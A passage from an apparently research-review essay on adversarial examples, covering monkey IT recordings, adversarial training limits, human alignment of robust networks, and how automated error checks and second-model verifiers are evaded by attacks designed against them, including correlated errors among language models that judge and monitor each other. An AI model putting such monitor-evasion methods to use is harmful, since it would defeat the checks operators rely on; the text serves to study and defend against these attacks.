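Signals from later to earlier stages of the visual cortex might correct a mistaken first impression. Looking for longer also lets a person average out noise and collect views from several fixation points. The behavioural evidence is mixed, since participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study made extra errors on strongly perturbed pictures even without a time limit.

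Reddy and colleagues average over five fixation points, which imitates repeated looks but involves no feedback. Yue and colleagues' filter does run as a loop, in which each cell's voltage depends on its own and its neighbours' voltages a moment earlier. They passed gradients through the filter by treating its 600 time steps as 600 layers. An attacker who knows the equations could unroll feedback between parts of a network in the same way, so feedback can make a network robust only if it makes the answer itself less sensitive to small changes.

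### Sensitive neurons

If any of these mechanisms makes the brain's responses stable, neurons at the end of the visual pathway should hardly react to small perturbations. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They recorded from 21 sites, using electrodes that pick up a small group of neighbouring neurons. Their measure of a site's sensitivity was

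the average over pictures of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

Here r is the site's response, δ is any perturbation within the budget, and σ is how much the response normally varies from picture to picture. Dividing by σ lets us compare neurons with the units of an artificial network.

The researchers couldn't compute gradients through the monkey's brain, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings and used it to compute perturbations. Each day they showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures, then used its responses to improve the network for the next session. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times.

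With the same limit on the size of the image change, the monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because the researchers could search for the most disruptive changes using the networks themselves, but had only an approximate model of the neurons.

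The sites responded even to perturbations with an L2 length of 1, which is less than changing one pixel from black to white. When people saw the original and perturbed pictures one after the other for 100 milliseconds each, they correctly judged whether the two were identical only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a length of 10, which is under 7 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly across the pixels, perturbed pictures from the category a site normally responded to least drove it to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the category it responded to most.

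Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile these results with stable behaviour. Primates might be less robust than they seem, or the brain might correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons. Suppose the brain judges whether a picture shows a dog by averaging the responses of 100 neurons. A perturbation that shifts only one of them by 3 units moves the average by 0.03. An attacker could move the average by 0.5 by shifting all 100 neurons by 0.5 in the same direction, but that may be much harder. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers recorded the monkey's neurons but didn't test what it recognised. The monkey also saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds, so the recordings can't show whether the neurons' responses would have settled with more time.

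### Steering several neurons at once

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* then targeted groups of neurons in three monkeys. The researchers recorded the responses of about ten sites in IT to some 10,000 pictures, fitted a network to those responses overnight, and tested new perturbations the next day. In one experiment, they tried to raise the activity of one site without affecting six others. The chosen site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second but averaged 514 for the perturbed pictures, while the other sites changed little.

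They could also change the activity of several sites in a chosen combination. On average, the intended change was 2.6 times as large as the unwanted one, although some combinations were much harder to produce than others. The method also worked on rapid sequences of cropped photographs that imitated a monkey looking around a scene. In one test with eleven perturbation goals, the changes in activity across six dimensions spelled out a recognisable "MIT".

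The researchers could barely see the perturbations, and they suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, neurons can be sensitive while recognition stays stable, because most changes an attacker can cause don't affect what the viewer sees. The combinations of neural activity that do matter might also be among those that are hard to produce. But IT has about 10 million neurons, and the researchers controlled about ten sites. They didn't test whether steering these sites changed what the monkeys recognised.

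### Nobody can compute a person's gradients

People may seem robust partly because nobody has been able to attack human vision directly, so they have been tested only with perturbations designed to fool neural networks. The multi-scale defence lost most of its apparent robustness when researchers designed an attack specifically for it. In the monkey experiments, perturbations became more effective as the models of the neurons improved.

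Even a model that predicts brain responses well may have the wrong gradients. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted 14 standard networks and some adversarially trained ones to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The models predicted the responses of areas that specialise in faces, bodies and scenes about equally well. But perturbations too small for people to notice drastically changed the standard models' predictions, and a perturbation made on one standard model hardly affected the others. The standard models therefore can't all have the brain's gradients, and if an attack based on one of them fails to fool people, that is little evidence that no other small change would.

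Perturbations made on the adversarially trained models transferred better and changed the pictures in ways that made sense. For example, those meant to excite the face area made a picture look more like a face. The effects on the brain are still only predictions, because the researchers have not shown the altered pictures to people in a scanner.

The strongest evidence that attackers' greater access to networks doesn't fully explain human robustness comes from Veerabadran and colleagues. They compared people with a network that the attacker hadn't used to make the perturbations, and the network still did far worse. However, that network was more similar than a person is to the networks the attacker did use. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly even between networks that learn in different ways, so a fairer comparison would use a network that learned without labels. It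 would also limit the attacker to the information they could get from a person, such as a few thousand noisy answers. If an ordinary network then looked as robust as people do, much of the apparent difference would come from the difference in access.

A more direct test would repeat Guo and colleagues' method with a person's answers in place of neural responses. Researchers would fit a model to one person's answers, use it to perturb clear pictures within a small limit, and refit it after each session. If the person's error rate kept rising, that would favour the unequal-access explanation. If it stayed near zero even though the model accurately predicted the person's responses to perturbed pictures, the person would probably be robust. Accurate predictions for ordinary pictures alone wouldn't be enough, as the brain-scan study shows. Other people would also need to judge the perturbed pictures,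 to distinguish a weakness in one person's vision from a real change in the picture's content.

Experiments on monkeys could help explain any robustness that remained. Researchers would train a monkey to report what it sees, then perturb pictures to shift the activity of neurons in its inferior temporal (IT) cortex towards the pattern for a different object. If the activity shifted but the monkey still chose the right object, the brain would have to be correcting the error when it reads those neurons, or in parts of IT that the electrodes missed. Varying the viewing time would show whether the correction depends on a longer look.

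## How far training closes the gap

The networks that best withstand attack get their robustness from adversarial training, in which they learn from attacks made against them. They do not imitate any feature of the eye or the brain.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to every picture:

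min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the weights, f_θ is the network with those weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The perturbation δ must stay within the budget, usually 8/255 for each pixel value.

The inner loop uses projected gradient descent to approximate the perturbation that maximizes the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of size 2/255. The outer loop then adjusts the weights once to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The next batch needs new attacks, because perturbations that fooled the model before the update may not fool it afterward. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

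The outer loop trains the network to rely less on non-robust features, because these features tend to indicate the wrong label in the pictures the inner loop produces. This may also explain why making a network more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs, where those features are useful.

### The best results so far

An ordinary network at the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 labels 44.04% correctly under attack. The best result was 65.87% at the end of 2020 and 71.07% at the end of 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and their network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

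The model tables that Croce and colleagues maintain gave these as the best results in May 2026:

| Pictures | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same network's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |

The ImageNet figure probably understates what training can achieve, because the tables don't include the network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024). Wang reports that this network, trained on a collection of more than a billion pictures, beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points.

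To keep out defences that merely hide their gradients, Croce and colleagues' leaderboard accepts only networks that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and solve no optimisation problem while classifying. The multi-scale defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan would be excluded because it uses randomness. The standard attacks sometimes overestimate a network's robustness, so the leaderboard also records the lowest robust accuracy measured for each network. One modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, which would have put it first. A more suitable attack reduced this to 73.10%, just below the original network's score.

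Adversarial training protects a network much better against the kinds of changes used in training than against changes in general. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the usual set of corruptions.

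### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Niklas Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | All robust networks with an exact match, against the same design | All robust networks, against the best ordinary network | Ten most robust networks, against the best ordinary network |
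|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |

Comparing robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design is the best guide to how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs, and some were trained on far more data. Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 networks. The true loss of accuracy may be larger than this column suggests, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra pictures.

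Robust training reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary result rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary network and 26.29% of attacks fool the robust one. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. Below that rate, it gives human reviewers more mistakes to find. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an error that an attacker chose may do far more damage than an accidental one.

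### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training simply needed more resources. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used image generators to make the rest. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of its training set:

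L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones.

The law indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation, did about one percentage point better.

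Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect generated pictures. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is between a hundred million and a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% network. These estimates are imprecise because they extrapolate so far, and they apply to one family of networks and one training method. The researchers conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and designs.

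Large general-purpose models remain vulnerable too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report that subtle image changes mislead GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three commercial models that answer questions about pictures.

### Attacked pictures that really have changed

A 90% ceiling on accuracy could mean that some pictures no longer match their labels after being attacked. The standard attacks fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of those pictures, then the originals. The researchers assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371, as the network had, and calculated an average human accuracy of 90.46%.

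The three people labelled the 2,629 pictures correctly about 64% of the time. They also mislabelled more than one in ten of the originals, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors.

The researchers then looked for "invalid" pictures, ones that no longer clearly showed the original object. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers, one of which was GPT-4, got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid pictures, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. A reviewer who saw one of these without the original would have no reason to object. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

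RobustBench's budgets are meant to be too small to change what a picture shows. On these tiny images, a budget of 8/255 is apparently large enough to do so for about 7% of the test set, so a network that labelled exactly what people see could not score 100%. Excluding those pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap stays at 17 percentage points, so they don't explain why networks do worse than people.

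The human figure of 90.46% comes from three researchers who knew the project, and the attack targeted the network's weak points, not theirs. It also isn't a fixed limit of human vision. Perturbations made on robust networks affect people more than those made on ordinary ones, so attacks on an even more robust network might produce more invalid pictures. The figure's close match with the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

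### Do robust networks see as people do?

Several experiments suggest that adversarial training makes networks more like people. Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations made on robust networks to change what people reported seeing. In an earlier study, described by Reznik and colleagues, Golan and colleagues (2020) generated small pictures that an ordinary network and a robust one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network.

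Researchers can also look for pictures that a network treats as equivalent. In 2023, Feather and colleagues generated pictures that produced nearly the same internal signals in a network as a given photograph. People could not recognise the pictures that matched the late layers of ordinary networks, but they found those made from robust networks much easier to recognise.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found a limit to this advantage. They searched for pictures that roughly preserved a network's response to one class, such as "cup", while changing either the pixels or the signals in an earlier layer as much as possible. They then asked 25 people to choose among 12 labels for each picture. When the search changed the pixels, people recognised the robust network's pictures more easily than the ordinary network's. When it changed the signals in a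 deep layer instead, the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier.

### Pictures that divide robust networks

To make their 1,008 pictures, Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two at a time, and gave each one a different target class, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator to make this sum as small as possible:

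−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the probability the first network gives its target class A, and p₂(B) is the probability the second gives its target class B. The sum is 1.39 if both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.21 if both are 0.9. It approaches zero only when both networks are nearly certain of their targets. The search compared the scores of many candidate pictures and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not mislead it. The generator had learned from photographs, which kept its pictures looking like objects. In the earlier study, which adjusted pixels directly, pictures that two robust networks classified differently often didn't look like anything.

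Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of targets. For each pair of targets, the researchers made three pictures with each of the six pairs of networks. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures, so ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On the pictures made to test it, each network matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices, while the majority choice of the other viewers matched 85.0% to 86.8%. When people said they were certain, the networks did about the same, matching 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice matched about 93%.

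The experiment's design partly explains these scores near 50%. The two networks that a picture targets always choose opposite labels, so a person must agree with exactly one of them. The four networks' scores therefore have to average about 50%, whatever people see, but individual networks can score higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real people, no network stood out, which is good evidence that none of the four categorises these pictures as people do. But the 50% figure can't measure how much any network's choices differ from people's.

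The 17 robust networks that the search did not target give a better measure of that distance. The search did not force them to disagree with each other, so their scores did not have to average 50%. They averaged 67.3%, and the best reached 73.2%. The original four did about as well, between 64.6% and 72.0%, on pictures designed to make the other networks disagree. Their scores near 50% therefore came from being targeted, not from being unusually poor networks.

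The 67.3% agreement between a single network and a single person is fairly compared with the 81.3% agreement between two people. A majority vote predicts a person's choice somewhat better than another individual does, because it averages out individual quirks. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. It probably overstates how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs, since the search selected pictures on which robust networks disagreed.

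Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited range of adversarial training, which requires stable answers only within a small distance of the training photographs. These pictures lie outside that range. A network can meet the requirement and still draw the border between "lion" and "race car" quite differently from people. The researchers found no reliable link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 networks. However, all 17 ranked near the top of the leaderboard, so a comparison over a wider range of robustness might show a link.

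### Comparing networks with monkeys

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compares networks with the visual cortex of two monkeys. It uses recordings of 100 neurons from each monkey, made while the animal looked at 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes, such as cars and chairs. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex and V4, an earlier area that feeds into it.

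For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, the researchers calculated the weighted sum of neural responses that best separated the two, and used it to score every picture. The closer a car's score is to the middle, the easier the car is to confuse with a chair. They then scored the same pictures using the signals in a network's last internal layer and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores within each class. A high correlation means that the cars hardest to tell from chairs using the neural responses also tend to be the hardest using the network's signals.

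After a correction for noise in the recordings, the correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between monkeys and networks averaged 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks correlated at 0.69 with one another, so the training had made them more similar to each other but no more similar to the monkeys.

The 0.57 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only two animals. The monkeys also made no choices, so the scores measure the most that could be read from the recorded neurons, which may differ from what the animals perceived. Still, the result agrees with Reznik and colleagues' finding, even though the two studies used different pictures and methods.

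The findings of Reznik and colleagues and Qian and colleagues are compatible with the evidence that robust networks and primates share some sensitivities. That evidence comes from Guo and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues, who measured how small or moderate changes to a photograph affected the response, which is close to what adversarial training controls. Reznik and colleagues and Qian and colleagues compared how networks and primates sort whole sets of pictures, which adversarial training controls much less.

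Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to learn what pictures of each class look like, as image generators do, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Golan and colleagues found that such classifiers predicted people's judgements of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures better than ordinary classifiers did. No one yet knows whether this would also be true for pictures on which robust ImageNet networks disagree.

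## Errors that automated checks do not flag

The most robust CIFAR-10 network still mislabels about a quarter of pictures under attack, so operators try to detect the errors they can't prevent. An automated check typically computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is unusual. The operator sets the alarm threshold using unaltered inputs, often so that 5% of them cause false alarms. To avoid detection, an attacker needs an altered input that gets a wrong label but an ordinary score, and a standard attack already produces one against some common checks.

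### Confidence in the wrong label

The simplest check flags labels to which the classifier gives a low probability. It works well on accidental errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested it on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. For a randomly chosen pair of one correctly labelled image and one mislabelled image, the correct label had the higher probability 92% of the time. For a different group of networks sorting retinal scans, the figure was 78%.

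A check that flags low-confidence predictions fails badly under attack. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent to alter images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The classifier then gave a random attacked image higher confidence than a random unaltered one about 98% of the time. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) also reports that a classifier can mislabel an adversarial example with higher confidence than it labeled the original image.

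Adversarial images can pass a confidence check because the attack continues past the boundary between two labels. Just past the boundary, the two labels have nearly equal probabilities, so the low confidence might trigger an alarm. Projected gradient descent uses its remaining steps to raise the loss further, which moves the image away from the boundary and raises confidence in the wrong label. In the panda example, the classifier gave the correct label 57.7% confidence before the photograph was altered and gave "gibbon" 99.3% afterward. A check that flags predictions below 90% confidence would have passed the altered photograph, even though it would have flagged the original.

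An operator could flag unusually high confidence instead, but an attacker could then stop the attack once confidence reaches an ordinary level. Adversarial training helps somewhat. According to *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), ordinary networks are highly over-confident under gradient attacks. However, confidence was equally useful for detecting errors in ordinary and robust networks when they were tested on unaltered pictures, common corruptions and an attack that uses no gradients.

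The energy score uses all of the classifier's raw scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

A low energy score is suspicious because it means that no label has a high raw score. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat raw scores of 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car". Its confidence in "cat" is 97.6% and the energy score is 5.02. If an attack changes the raw scores to 1, 9 and 0, the confidence in "dog" is 99.95% and the energy score is 9.00. Both values look safer than before because the attack raised the highest raw score, on which both depend.

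### Looking inside the network and editing the picture

Feature-distance checks use the list of numbers in one of the network's internal layers, usually the last. From ordinary pictures, the program learns the average of each number for each class and how much it usually varies. A simple version then measures how far a new picture lies from the average of its assigned class:

d² = the sum of ((fⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² over all numbers j

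Here fⱼ is the picture's value for number j, μⱼ is the class average and σⱼ is how much that number usually varies. A difference of 2 from the average adds 0.25 to the total if the number usually varies by 4, but 400 if it usually varies by 0.1. The check can therefore detect a picture that the classifier labels confidently through an unusual combination of internal signals. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for numbers that tend to vary together.

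Another kind of check makes small edits to the picture and watches what changes. Kalita and Singh rotated each picture by two degrees, made it slightly brighter, raised its contrast, added faint noise, blurred it and compressed it as a JPEG. Their consistency score falls if the label or the confidence changes under these edits. They also measured how far the edits moved the picture's internal features. The table shows how often each check ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%:

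| What the check measures | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Energy score | 36.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Feature distance | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Consistency under small edits | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Movement of features under small edits | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

Larger perturbation budgets make feature distance a better check and consistency a worse one. Apparently, stronger perturbations produce more unusual features and wrong labels that small edits are less likely to undo. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that random edits rarely undo ordinary attacks at a budget of 16.

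### Pictures that only the network recognises

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published by Ali Borji in July 2026, tested the checks on the opposite failure, in which a picture changes as much as possible but the network keeps its original label. At each step, the method lowers the loss for that label and, if the picture is still too close to the original, pushes it further away. On CIFAR-10, the largest changes had an L2 norm of about 16, roughly as large as the picture content itself. The pictures became coloured noise, but the network still gave them their original labels with almost 100% confidence.

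The checks' thresholds were set to flag 5% of unaltered pictures. At those thresholds, the confidence and energy checks flagged none of these images, and the feature-distance check flagged all of them. The confidence check also missed every ordinary adversarial example, while the feature-distance check caught 98%. The advantage of feature distance depends on the network's design. On a small vision transformer (a network built from self-attention layers), it caught only 43% to 50% of the altered images.

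Borji also ran a pilot in which five people made 260 judgements. They correctly named 85% of the unaltered pictures but only 8% or 9% of those in the two most heavily altered groups, for which they usually answered "cannot tell". Each group of altered pictures received only 12 to 23 judgements, so the pilot can't give precise rates, but the drop is large enough to support the claim that people no longer recognise the most heavily altered pictures.

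The classifier's label is right for the original photograph, but nothing a person can see in the altered picture justifies it, so whether it counts as an error depends on how error is defined. An operator who relied on the classifier's confidence could not tell that it was labelling noise.

### Attacks designed to pass the check

The feature-distance check caught all of Borji's images only because the attack did not account for it. Feature distance has gradients, so an attacker can reduce it while keeping the label fixed. When Borji changed the attack to include a small penalty for feature distance, detection fell from 100% to zero. At least 99% of the images kept their label, and the changes were as large as before. The images also passed a second feature-distance check fitted to different pictures, so an attacker needs to know what kind of check is in use but not its exact settings.

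Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked several checks directly on three image collections. At a budget of 8, the confidence, energy and feature-distance checks each missed 97% to 100% of the successful attacks designed for them. A check that performs well against a standard attack may therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who knows about the check.

Designing an attack to pass a check can make it less successful at changing the label. Kalita and Singh designed an attack to change the label and keep the new label stable under their six edits. At a budget of 8, a moderate penalty for instability reduced the attack's success from 100% to 86%, and the check's ranking accuracy from 76% to 67%. A heavy penalty made the attacked images look more stable than unaltered ones, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the label. They didn't test stronger attacks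 of this kind. The multi-scale defence collapsed under an attack designed for it, which is a reason to expect that a better method could both change the label reliably and pass the check.

### Asking a second model

Another kind of check runs a second classifier on the same picture and raises an alarm when the two disagree. This works if the second classifier labels the picture correctly or makes a different mistake. But the two are likely to share non-robust features, so a perturbation made for one can fool the other.

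Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks intended to transfer. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and a budget of 16, and they made most of the perturbations on one convolutional network, ResNet-50. The table shows how often some of these attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself, another convolutional network and a vision transformer:

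| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated short steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Best untargeted attack | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| A targeted attack that transfers well | 100% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

The best attack removes most of the advantage that makes a vision transformer look like an excellent checker for ResNet-50 under the basic attack. It computes gradients from many transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the picture, which favours changes that don't depend on the details of one network. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, has a similar but weaker effect.

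The untargeted rates overstate how many errors would escape an agreement check. If ResNet-50 labels a dog "cat" and the transformer labels it "fox", both are wrong, but the check flags the image because the labels differ. To avoid detection, an attacker needs both networks to give the same wrong label, which is what the last row measures. The transformer gave the targeted attack's chosen label 41.5% of the time. Against an adversarially trained network, the highest targeted success rate was 45.2%, achieved with a different attack method.

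Using several models offers little protection if the attacker can compute perturbations on all of them at once. When Wang and colleagues did this with four convolutional networks by averaging their outputs, each network mislabelled at least 99.4% of the pictures.

Similar designs are more likely to fail together. In medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that perturbations transferred 91.1% to 93.4% of the time between vision transformers, compared with 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

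Using two robust networks doesn't solve the problem either. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained robust versions of 36 network designs and tested transfer between a selection of ordinary and robust networks, again with a budget of 16. Perturbations made on ordinary networks left other ordinary networks with 33% accuracy and robust ones with 48%, while perturbations made on robust networks left other robust networks with 13%. These figures include mistakes the networks would have made without the perturbations, but they suggest that a robust network is a better checker for an ordinary network than for another robust one. This is consistent with Qian and colleagues' finding that robust networks closely resemble one another.

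Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the second model to give a different answer when the first is wrong. Their verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, a program searches for perturbations that make the classifier give a chosen wrong label and also lower the probability the verifier gives the right one. The verifier then learns to label these perturbed inputs correctly. After training, it flags an input when it gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. When they attacked both models together at a budget of 8, the verifier missed 51% to 57% of successful attacks, depending on the image dataset. On CIFAR-10, a version without this adversarial training missed 99.8%.

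The improvement did not carry over reliably to other perturbations. When an attack could make changes of L2 length up to 3, the verifier missed about 95% on two collections and 38% on the third. That limit is six times RobustBench's usual L2 budget, so the larger perturbations may explain some of the failures.

### Calculating shared error

Two accurate models can be a poor combination if they are wrong about the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens:

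shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the models err independently and rises as their errors coincide more often.

Suppose a classifier is wrong in 10% of cases and its checker in 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases, and the checker catches 95% of the classifier's errors. If their errors are correlated, both can be wrong in up to 5% of cases, the smaller of the two error rates. The correlation is then about 0.69, and the checker misses half of the classifier's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in about 2.5% of cases, five times the independent figure. The number of missed errors can therefore differ tenfold for the same two error rates.

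When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they always give the same answer. With many labels, they can give different wrong answers, so the formula gives an upper limit on the errors that an agreement check misses.

An attack changes the error rates. If it fools the classifier every time, p₁ is 1 and the second term is zero, so shared error equals p₂, the checker's error rate on the attacked images. For a vision transformer checking ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues' results suggest this rate would be 7.5% for the basic attack and 90.6% for the best one. The difference would not show up in either network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

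### Correlated mistakes in language models

Most direct measurements of how often a model and its automated checker make the same mistake come from studies of language models, which developers now use to grade and monitor one another. These studies use written questions and claims, with no perturbed images and no attacker.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

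similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 90% to the correct answer among ten options. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity score is about 0.47. Goel and colleagues sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

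Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one judge rated a small model from its own family as correct 71% of the time and a larger model from another developer as correct 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. These are correlations. Goel and colleagues could not test whether judging improves when models are less similar, because they could not reduce similarity without also changing the models' abilities. The models are also well behind today's best, so the trend may have changed.

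A natural remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. Each model judged the same claims separately, and a shared error meant that both models in a pair accepted a false claim. The researchers read the judgements from the models' internal signals using two kinds of simple classifier, called probes:

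| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims both models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both probes, but shared error fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This was partly because the mixed pairs happened to include some less accurate models, which increased p₁p₂. With this imbalance removed, mixing families still reduced shared error by at most about one point. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator's choice of the two models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

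The formula also applies to image classifiers, and there too a checker that is less similar to the model it checks can be worse if it makes more mistakes. The measured percentages don't apply to image classifiers. The results of Goel and colleagues also don't show that perturbations transfer better between more capable image classifiers, because two models can get the same hard questions wrong without sharing a weakness that an attack could exploit.

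### The case for automated checks

Automated checks are fast enough to examine every input. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that their system takes between 0.36 and 1.4 milliseconds per image. At the slower speed, it could process a million pictures in about 23 minutes, while a person who spent five seconds on each would need almost 1,400 hours. Kalita and Singh's consistency checks ran 8 to 15 times slower than the classifier alone, but still far faster than a person. A program with fixed settings also applies the same threshold to every picture.

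These advantages matter most for accidental errors, which the confidence check ranks well, and against attackers who don't know about the check. Feature distance caught 98% of Borji's ordinary adversarial examples. Combining checks could also force an attacker to satisfy several conditions at once.

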